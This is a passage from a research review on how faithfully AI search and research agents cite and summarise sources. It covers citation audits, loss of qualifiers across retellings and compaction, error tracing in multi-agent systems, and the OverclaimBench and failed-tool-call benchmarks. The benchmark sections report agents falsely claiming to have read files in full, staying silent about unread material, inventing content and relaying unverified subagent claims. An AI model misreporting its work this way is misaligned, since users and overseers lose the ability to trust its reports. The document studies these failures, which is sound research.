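| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. One overview said that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, while a cited page said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available from the company AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. Ambiguous claims are less clearly failures, because at least one cited page supports them. Without them, the rate would be 9.6%.

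Xu and colleagues pooled all the pages cited in an overview, typically eight. This made the test lenient, because a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page. But they excluded social media and video sites, which supplied about 14% of the references, so some claims labelled "omitted" may have had support in a post or video.

Two people reviewed 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 of the failures they examined, but found that the model had overrated the support for 2 of the 40 claims it had accepted. If those two claims had no support, and 5% of all accepted claims were also unsupported, the real failure rate would be about 15%. The reviewers used the references that the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed supporting passages that it had also missed.

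Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of claims that were supported.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

A second study of AI Overviews from early 2026 found a failure rate three times as high as 11%: *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 33% of 4,876 claims had no support in the cited sources. The 11% rate alone therefore doesn't show that AI Overviews are more faithful than research agents.

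The two studies used different searches and checked the claims against different text. Oumi, which sells tools for building models that detect such errors, used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Google objected that these don't resemble real searches. Oumi also checked claims only against the extract that each link highlights, while Xu and colleagues used those extracts and the rest of the page. A claim supported only elsewhere on the page would therefore fail in Oumi's study and pass in theirs. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have read more than the extracts.

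The other studies differ at least as much.

| Study | What it counts | Text it checks | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences paired with a citation | The cited page | 23% to 61% (commercial models) |
| Jeong | Citations that lead to a real paper | Title and abstract | 10.6% or 15.9% |
| Chaganti | Claims with a citation | The cited paper | 42% (1,500 characters shown) |
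| BBC/EBU | Whole answers | Sources, as judged by journalists | 31% |
| Xu and colleagues | All claims | All cited pages except social media | 11.0% |
| Webb | All claims | Highlighted extracts | 33% |

The score for the four-sentence answer about the falls drug depends on which rule is used. Chaganti's rule excludes the uncited first sentence, and two of the other three are supported, so the score is 67%. The rule Onweller and colleagues use assigns the first sentence to the trial report, so the score is two out of four, or 50%. Xu and colleagues' rule lets the leaflet support the claim about the tablet, which raises the score to 75%. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) uses another rule, which checks uncited text against every reference in the conversation.

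Counting failures by whole answer instead of by claim raises the failure rate, as it does on Vectara's leaderboard. Xu and colleagues found about 13 claims per overview, so the share of overviews with at least one failure is probably well above 11%. The BBC/EBU figure of 31% covers only answers whose sourcing problems a journalist considered significant, but it includes answers with no links, which a study that counts only citations would exclude.

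A comparison is safer when one team applies the same method twice. The BBC repeated its earlier study as part of the EBU project and found that the share of answers with any significant problem, not just in sourcing, had fallen from 51% to 37%.

Oumi also ran its test on AI Overviews with the same 158 questions before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of right answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of answers that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Google may also have changed how it chooses the highlighted extracts, which would lower support in Oumi's test even if the full pages still contained the facts. Either way, someone who checked only whether the answers were right would have recorded an improvement.

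## Descriptions passed between agents or recalled later

A citation audit compares a finished sentence with a web page, but the model that wrote the sentence may never have had that page in its context. In the multi-agent systems described earlier, subagents read the sources and return condensed findings, and a main agent writes the report from these notes. This helps keep the main agent from running out of context, but the main agent can't tell an invented detail in a note from a real one without opening the source.

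A single agent ends up in the same position on a long task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called compaction. When the history fills about 90% to 95% of the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, the software prompts the model to summarise its work so far, then starts a fresh context from that summary. The software may keep the full history in storage, but anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

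The model also has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. *KVMem* (2026) formalises this problem by noting that two different histories can produce the same summary, so a reader can't tell from the summary which one it came from. For example, "Falls dropped 18% in the trial" could summarise a 12-week trial or a two-year one. If the user later asks how long the trial lasted, an agent that has only this sentence must reopen the source, say it doesn't know, or guess.

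### The arithmetic of retelling

A retelling is any step in which a model rewrites what it received and passes on only the new version. A finding from the invented falls trial could easily go through four retellings. A search tool summarises the page, a subagent turns the summary into a note, compaction shortens the main agent's history, and the main agent writes the report.

The simplest model assumes that every retelling keeps a given qualifier with the same probability p, whatever happened at the earlier steps:

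> chance that a qualifier survives n retellings = pⁿ

If the probability p that a qualifier survives one retelling is 0.9, the probability that it survives four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about a third of qualifiers are lost.

The trial has at least three qualifiers that matter to a patient: the funder, the age limit and the interval. If each survives independently of the others, all three reach the reader 28% of the time and none do 4% of the time. In the remaining 68%, the reader gets only one or two and cannot know that others existed.

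### Why real losses don't follow the formula

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash retell an invented news story about a city renovating its libraries. They ran 100 chains of 100 retellings, with the same instruction at each step to share the important parts with the next agent. About two-thirds of the 26 details they tracked disappeared within 20 retellings. Then the losses almost stopped, and 8.8 details were left on average at the end.

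Salle and colleagues looked at rules instead of facts. Their agents had to rebuild existing software and were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet, or derive their version from the original. On average, the first summary of an agent's history left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) used a simulated conversation containing 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. A model summarised the conversation, then summarised again after more work. The table compares all three results with those expected if the rate of loss were constant.

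| Study | Early result | Prediction at a constant rate | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | 34% kept after 20 retellings | Under 1% after 100 | 34% |
| Salle and colleagues | About 67% kept after 1 summary | 2% after 10 | About 33% |
| Zahn and Chana | 91% kept after 1 summary | 75% after 3 | 46% |

The first two rows show losses slowing down. Some details are much easier to lose than others, so those that survive the early retellings are harder to lose. A model that kept a detail once will probably keep it again. The runs that Salle and colleagues followed to a tenth summary may also differ from the rest, since some models filled their contexts much faster than others.

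In the third row, the losses sped up. Perhaps the first summary had room for all 20 decisions, but the later ones did not because they also had to cover the new work. A summary that looks complete after one round is therefore weak evidence that the summary after the third round will be complete.

Qualifiers also disappear together. One sentence of the invented abstract gives the trial's funder, length and age group, and a summariser that cuts the sentence loses all three. The chance that all the qualifiers survive is therefore higher than the formula gives, and so is the chance that none do. Similarly, subagents that run on the same model will tend to drop the same things, so using several helps less than it should.

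Whether a detail survives also depends on what it is and how the source presents it. In the library story, the name of the city survived every chain, but half of the hedges were gone after a single retelling. This suggests that 0.9 may be far too high for hedges, though the result rests on two phrases in one short article. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether summarisers keep the instructions that users give coding agents in passing, such as a limit on how to do the work. On real histories, none of the summarisers kept more than 28.6% of these instructions. Instructions were more likely to survive if they were repeated, placed late or worded strictly. Researchers rarely do any of this with the caveats in their papers. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated texts back and forth, and the amount of distortion depended on which languages the chain passed through.

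### Certainty and attribution

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's second experiment, repeated retelling made tentative texts firmer and overconfident ones more moderate. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored each for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 retellings they were all close to 4.4. This complicates their suggestion that losing hedges makes claims sound more certain.

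This may help explain why Belem and colleagues found that models usually strengthen claims from academic abstracts, which tend to be cautiously worded. It also means that a long chain can damage the reader's judgement even if it doesn't strengthen claims on average, because speculative and well-established claims end up sounding alike. However, few research systems retell anything 100 times, and the experiment used only one model.

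Part of the problem is the format agents use to pass on their work. A subagent that is 95% sure of an answer and one that is 55% sure may both send the same sentence or search query. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the receiving agent then acts with unwarranted confidence because the format doesn't convey the subagent's uncertainty.

Attribution disappears in a similar way. Many agents store short notes, or memories, for later tasks. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The user lives in Seattle", which an agent might write either because the user said so or because the agent read it in a document. They built pairs of histories that contained the same claim from different origins, and tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. When the user had not stated or endorsed the claim, the agents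 stored it in 26.0% of cases. About two-thirds of those stored notes (17.8% of all such cases) gave the claim more authority than its origin justified.

When the researchers told agents only to store the claim, the agents wrote a note that overstated its authority in 55.8% of the cases in which the user had not stated or endorsed it. When the researchers also told them to preserve who said it, how certainly they said it, and whether the user had endorsed it, this fell to 9.9%, and the agents stored the claim about as often. Much of the loss therefore happens because agents are not asked to keep this information, rather than because they are unable to.

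### Finding the agent that made the mistake

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where real research systems go wrong, which experiments with artificial chains can't show. It covers MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the top three open-source systems on a public leaderboard in May 2026. In each, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes and a main agent produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the first draft.

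Their test compares each agent's output only with what that agent received. An agent that faithfully repeats a false note passes, because the mistake belongs to whoever wrote the note. For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) goes through these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Do the agent's inputs fully support the sentence? If not, it is a hallucination.
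2. Do the inputs that have citations support it by themselves? If not, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the agent dropped it.
4. Do the sentence's citations cover the inputs it needed? If not, they are insufficient.

For extracts copied word for word from a page, the judge checks only whether the whole page supports them, because an extract can leave out context that changes its meaning.

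The researchers ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to 10 outputs per agent for each question. The table shows the share of sampled outputs with a mistake.

| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summarise one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
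| Draft the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Produce the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases, while the searcher that merged several made them in 62%. The researchers' notes, which also combine pages, were nearly as bad or worse. Merging probably accounts for much of the gap, but the agents differ in other ways too. AI-Q gets its multi-page summaries from an outside search company and runs its researcher on a small model. Among the agents that summarise one page, TrajectoryKit's small open model made far more mistakes than the OpenAI model in MS-Agent. Nobody has yet tested the same model on one page and then on several, with everything else unchanged.

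To check the method, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two people labelled each sentence (kappa 0.71), and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the final human label for 76% of sentences (kappa 0.62) and picked the same supporting passages in 75% of relevant cases. The students' instructions mention only sentences from final reports, so the check seems to cover the main agent and not the searchers. The exact rates in the table are therefore uncertain, but errors by the judge could hardly produce the gap between 0.9% and 62%.

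Like other checks of whether a source supports a claim, the method can't detect a missing qualifier. These rates measure only what agents add and how they cite it, so the total loss of fidelity is larger.

### One invented claim, from search to report

Hirsch and colleagues traced one claim through AI-Q. The question was about the space between the Earth and the Moon, and the US Space Force had set up a new office to coordinate its programmes there. According to the searcher's summary of several web pages, the office would share its tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian users, and the data would go into joint databases. None of the pages mentioned either commitment.

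The researcher's note repeated the claim that the office "will integrate SSA data into joint databases" (SSA, or space situational awareness, is the tracking of objects in space). The note linked to two real articles that the searcher had supplied with the claim. The main agent then wrote in the report of "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" and cited three articles.

The researcher and the main agent both passed their tests because each had described its input correctly, but the reader received an invented claim with three working links to relevant articles. The claim's wording had also become vaguer than the searcher's, which would make it harder to disprove.

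In another case, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling changes in the size of a computer cluster, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The main agent condensed this to "scheduled bounds on node pools via managed capabilities". An engineer who tried the invented commands would have discovered the problem at once, but the report omitted them.

### Why most errors began with the main agent

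Cases like these were in the minority. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports to their source and found that 84.7% began with the main agent and 14.8% with the researcher agents. Yet the main agent made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, less than half the researcher agents' rate.

The main agent writes every sentence the reader sees, while many of the researchers' faulty sentences never reach the report. In the report, 41.3% of the sentences that needed a citation lacked adequate support from the sources they cited. If the main agent makes a mistake of its own in 30.9% of sentences, those mistakes alone could account for about three-quarters of the failures.

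The tracing rule further raises the main agent's share of errors, because tracing starts with the main agent and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher subagent invents a claim and the main agent repeats it without a link, the method records a missing citation by the main agent and never examines the researcher. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the main agent did something wrong, and subagents may have contributed to many of the same errors.

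Most of the main agent's errors concerned citations. About 30% of its errors were hallucinations, and the most common error was leaving out the citation. In MS-Agent, nearly all of the main agent's errors were of this kind, partly because its reports sometimes cited the identification codes of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, all errors began with the main agent and 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that didn't contain it.

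References to private notes are common outside research reports too. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, collected 480 replies from eight models working on long projects and tested whether the person who had asked for the work could understand them. A judge model, which agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, rated 54% of the replies as failing. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 explained a result as "exactly R07's stated failure mode". R07 was a paper the agent had read and the user had never heard of, so the user had no way to check whether the description was faithful.

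### Passing on extracts instead of notes

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with raw extracts from the pages the notes cited, because extracts had proved the most reliable material in the system. The other added a sentence to the main agent's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
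| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Raw extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points, and the extracts raised precision by 6.5, with almost no effect on quality. The standard errors for recall are between three and four points, so a gain of five could be due to chance. Because every version used the same questions, a more sensitive paired comparison was possible, but the paper doesn't report one. The evidence that the extracts improved precision is somewhat stronger.

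The instruction had its intended effect. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% of the main agent's errors to 13%. But the instruction can't correct an invented claim that arrives with a citation, like the one about the Space Force. Giving the main agent extracts can correct such a claim, because the agent no longer sees the searcher's summary or the researcher's version of it. Neither change was tested for its effect on omitted qualifiers, and a short extract may leave out the age limit just as a note would.

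### Recalling a source after the history is summarised

Users often ask follow-up questions about a paper the agent read much earlier, but there is little direct evidence on how faithfully agents answer them. The closest test of a search agent is a small one by He, described earlier. In that test, a summary kept the main facts from eight review articles but lost the figures from their appendices. Other studies test whether agents can recall isolated facts or finish a task.

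Zahn and Chana gave a Claude model 2,000 invented facts about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, had it compress them to about a 37th of their length, and tested it on 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12.

The 40% success rate is doubtful. A summary containing 40% of the facts would have fit 800 of them into about 3,000 characters, fewer than four characters each. The rate also conflicts with the paper's own comparison of models, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly after much milder compression, to a fifth or a tenth of the original length. In the same comparison, Claude Opus's success rate was 80% when the text was cut to half its length and 15% when it was cut to a tenth. Zahn and Chana were also promoting their own storage system. Their results show that heavy compression destroys precise facts, but they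 don't establish a reliable rate.

The model's honesty about the gaps is encouraging, but 12 cases are few, and its honesty may depend on the question. A question about binding strength prompts the model to look for a number and notice that it is missing, but nobody prompts it to look for a forgotten qualifier. When the project decisions disappeared from the summaries, the model used the usual defaults without reporting a gap. An agent that has lost the age limit of the falls trial would probably also describe the result without mentioning a limit.

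Agents can also forget information after summarizing it. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) measured both stages in systems that store memories for later use. The stores contained about 61% of the facts they should have, but the agents answered only about 49% of later questions correctly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested whether agents could finish a task after compaction. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted each one, and had one of 12 recent models summarise the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than it had needed before. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

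The interruption did more harm to web research the later it came. Agents finished 52.9% of the search tasks when it came a quarter of the way through, and 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, the completion rate instead rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A coding agent's progress is saved in its files, which it can reread, while most of what a search agent has learned exists only in its context.

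The researchers also compared the summaries with the histories in the failed runs. In many summaries of its own work, the agent presented an unconfirmed hypothesis as established, which is the same change as turning "may reduce" into "reduces". This happened in 56.7% of the runs where the agent stopped early with a wrong result and in 46.0% of those where it ran out of steps.

An agent could avoid some of this by reopening its sources, but access to them may not be enough. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve results over ordinary summaries. However, the tasks were mainly programming and research engineering, where the agent's other files may already have held what it needed.

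Summaries can also help a model answer correctly. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, VG and PS (2026) asked a very small model questions about recorded agent sessions. It answered 17.6% correctly when given the full history and 33.5% when given a summary. A weak model can lose track of a long text, so removing most of it may do more good than harm. The researchers were testing their own company's product, and the result may not apply to large models, which handle long contexts much better.

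### Errors from repeated editing

Research agents often revise a report several times, and TrajectoryKit replaces its whole draft at each revision. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what repeated rewriting does to a document. Its DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. A model makes a reversible change, such as splitting a ledger into one file per category, and is then asked to undo it. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is damage. Ten such pairs make 20 interactions.

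The three best models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average for all 19 models was about 50%. These percentages come from a similarity score that gives more weight to the important parts of each kind of document, so they don't measure the share of words corrupted. The next table compares the final scores with a constant rate of loss.

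| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Prediction after 20 | Actual score after 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

Damage slowed here too, perhaps because later edits often hit parts that were already broken. But early scores predicted final scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after 20. Giving models tools to edit files and run code didn't help, and GPT-5.4 scored about three points lower with them.

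DELEGATE-52 tests editing, where a model must preserve everything. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so the 25% figure doesn't estimate how much a description of a source would lose. The result does show that models can damage text they were only meant to rearrange, so a finding that was correct in an agent's first draft may be wrong by the fifth.

### Retelling among people

People lose qualifiers in the same way. A short letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital inpatients who received opioids. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than one in five mentioned that the patients were in hospital. Many used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general.

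In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) recount this case and look for the same effect across science. They matched each of 13 million citing sentences with the closest finding in the cited paper and used a trained model to score how well the two agreed, from 1 to 5. They then compared about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year that cited the same claim. In each pair, one paper cited only the original, and the other also cited an intermediary paper that had cited the original.

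Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on a scale of 1 to 5, which is a tiny difference. They also tended to score lower when the intermediary had described the original badly, as one would expect if errors pass from paper to paper. The method probably understates the effect of relying on a second-hand account, because every paper in the comparison cited the original and many of the authors must have read it. An agent that works from a subagent's notes often hasn't read the original. However, authors who cite an intermediary may differ in other ways, and a low score can mean a looser paraphrase instead of a mistake.

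People and models may lose different information when they summarise. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) had people summarise research papers from one another's summaries, and the outcomes and conclusions suffered most, with less damage to minor details such as a study's duration. In the model chains run by Ghafouri and Ferrara, duration was among the first details lost, while the main facts usually survived. The texts and instructions were too different for a firm comparison. But if the pattern in models holds, a report that has passed through several agents will usually still have the right subject and main finding, which makes missing qualifiers harder to notice.

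## Descriptions of material the agent never read

Agents also report on files they never opened and pages that never loaded, without even the secondhand information that a subagent's notes would provide.

In this failure, the agent states or implies that it read text that never entered its context. A reader can detect it by comparing the agent's report with its transcript, the full record of its tool calls, their outputs and its messages. Suppose the page with the invented falls trial returns an error, and the agent writes, "I read the full trial report, and it mentions no serious side effects." The claim to have read the report is false even if the part about side effects is true and the agent knows it from training.

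Describing material the agent never read differs from misreading, in which the text entered the context and the model got part of it wrong. It also differs from lying, which requires knowing that a statement is false and wanting someone to believe it. A transcript shows what an agent opened but not what it believed about its own work. The agent may have lost track of what it had read when the software compacted its history, or mistaken a list of file names for the files' contents. Showing intent requires other evidence, such as the model's internal states.

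### Reviews of unopened files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the settings of a cloud system (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and turn a software team's backlog into a plan (519). They also had to explain how they had scoped their reviews. Each set of files contained one to four planted defects.

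Limited context space can't explain most of the skipped files. The largest set, the proofs, came to about 381,000 tokens, which would fill 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models and less than half of each of the others. It is less certain that space can be ruled out for the four open-weight models.

Under a lenient rule, a file counted as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in any tool output, including a subagent's. When an agent left any file untouched, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or falsely claimed a full reading.

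The twelve models produced 1,140 reviews, and in 774 of them (67.9%) the agent left at least one file unread. Agents falsely claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the unread files in 27.5%, and acknowledged them in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and omissions as misleading, for a total of 80.4%.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Kept silent | Falsely claimed full reading | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
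| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 75.6% |
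| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59.0% |

Each row covers 100 reviews, except that Gemini refused the three tasks involving code and has only 40.

The models misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left a gap, its report always either disclosed it or contained a false claim. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap. The three GPT models disclosed the gap in only 14 of their 219 incomplete reviews.

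Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them "in full". Other reports were accurate word for word but didn't mention that the agent had left material unread. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model.

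A program counted the touched files, so the judge mainly had to distinguish admissions, silence and false claims. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each review eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews, and most disagreements were between silence and a false claim. The 80.4% figure is therefore stable, but the judge could still be making the same errors each time.

The rates probably don't carry over to easier work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They tested mainly Claude Opus while developing the tasks, which could have biased the results against that model, but Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate. False reports also occur in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made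 up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour (not of all sessions).

### Whether an agent has to read everything

An agent that searches 200 files for a dangerous command and opens only the ten that contain it may serve the user better than one that reads all 200. Smyth and colleagues accept this, so the 67.9% is not in itself a failure rate.

The objection is to how the agent reports what it read. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 said it had read about 100 files in full and covered the other 120 or so with targeted searches, and it listed what it had searched for. It had left 54 files untouched, but the judge counted the review as an admission that it had not read every file in full. An agent does learn something about a file from a search that finds nothing, but that only justifies saying "I searched all the files", not "I read all the files".

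The prompts asked about scope, so an agent that didn't mention hundreds of unopened files left out the main thing its reader needed. Silence is still easier to defend than a false claim, because someone who asks for a one-page brief may not assume that the agent read everything. False claims alone appeared in 52.8% of incomplete reviews, or 35.9% of all reviews.

The one-line rule also counts some false claims as true. GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs. It had read only 57% of the lines, but the researchers counted the claim as true because it had touched every file. Among the reviews that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

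### Missed defects

| Type of review | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Kept silent about a gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed full reading | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted a gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full reading missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Skipped reading probably caused both the false claims and the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read every relevant line, and 1.8% of the others. The false claims can't have caused the misses, because agents write their reports after the review.

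Even that explanation may not account for the whole difference, because the comparison pools five tasks. If agents made more false claims on the tasks with the hardest defects, that would also raise the ratio. Task difficulty does seem to affect the last row of the table, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were hard to spot.

The honest reviews therefore missed the most, but their readers knew what had gone unread. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 missed one of the three defects, but it reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap. A reader of that report could ask for a second pass. Sonnet 5's report on the same task missed all three defects and gave its reader no reason to ask for one.

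Even with a file in its context, an agent may describe what it expected the file to contain rather than what it does contain. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some of its reports the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

### Claims passed on from subagents

Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. However, the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% of all reviews to about 31%, and that total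 matters more to a user than the share among incomplete reviews.

The rise among incomplete reviews may also have an innocent explanation. If a subagent falsely claims to have read its whole share, the main agent may repeat the claim because nothing in its own context contradicts it. The experiment pools the reading of all the agents, so its results don't distinguish this case from one in which the main agent's context showed the gap. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues).

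### Content from failed tool calls

An agent that skips a file gets no reminder that it did so, but an agent whose tool call fails receives an error message. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models describe content they never received after such an error.

Each of the 100 tasks contains a request and a fixed record of a failed tool call, such as a page that timed out, a missing attachment, or a denied permission. The model sees the request and the failure, then writes a reply. Because the failure is fixed in advance, every model lacks the same material, and skill at choosing tools or retrying can't affect the score.

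Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, producing 3,600 replies. Human annotators checked the replies for false success claims (unsupported claims that the action had worked) and fabricated detail (such as a quotation or number attributed to a file the model never saw). With no special instructions, 22.8% of replies contained a false success claim and 28.3% contained fabricated detail. The table gives the rates of false success claims.

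| Model | No special instructions | Told to be transparent | Required to fill in a form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

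The form had four fields, for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Fabricated detail also fell, to 14.3% with the request for transparency and 0.8% with the form. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 89.2% with the request and 98.8% with the form, so the models weren't just refusing to help. But every tool call in the test failed, so a model that always reported failure would also score well. Zhu and colleagues also didn't report having a second person label the replies to check the annotations.

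Most of the false reports came from requests that pushed for them. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron falsely claimed success 85.0% of the time when the request forced a choice between answers. The rate was near zero when the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. The overall average implies a rate of roughly half for the remaining type of request, which pressed the model to conceal the failure. Each type used different tasks, so the wording may not be the only reason for the gap.

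OverclaimBench also tested Sonnet 5 and Terra, using neutral prompts, and most of their incomplete reviews were misleading. These models nearly always reported a failure when an error message showed it and they were under no pressure to hide it. The error message is a plausible reason for the difference, since after a long review an agent has to work out for itself which files it never opened. However, the tasks differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the same task with and without a visible reminder.

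### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, covers a newer model than any in these two studies. During training, an automated classifier flagged episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that earlier models had also trained on, the classifier flagged 0.18% of the new model's episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.16% to 0.30% for models more recent than Opus 4.6.

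These rates are much lower than those in OverclaimBench, and Claude Fable 5's own rate varies widely with the test. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.20% of Fable 5's training episodes. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's June system card, reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed in 39% of its reviews to have read all the material. These figures can all be right, because Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and most training tasks probably give a model less reason to skip work than a folder of 519 documents does.

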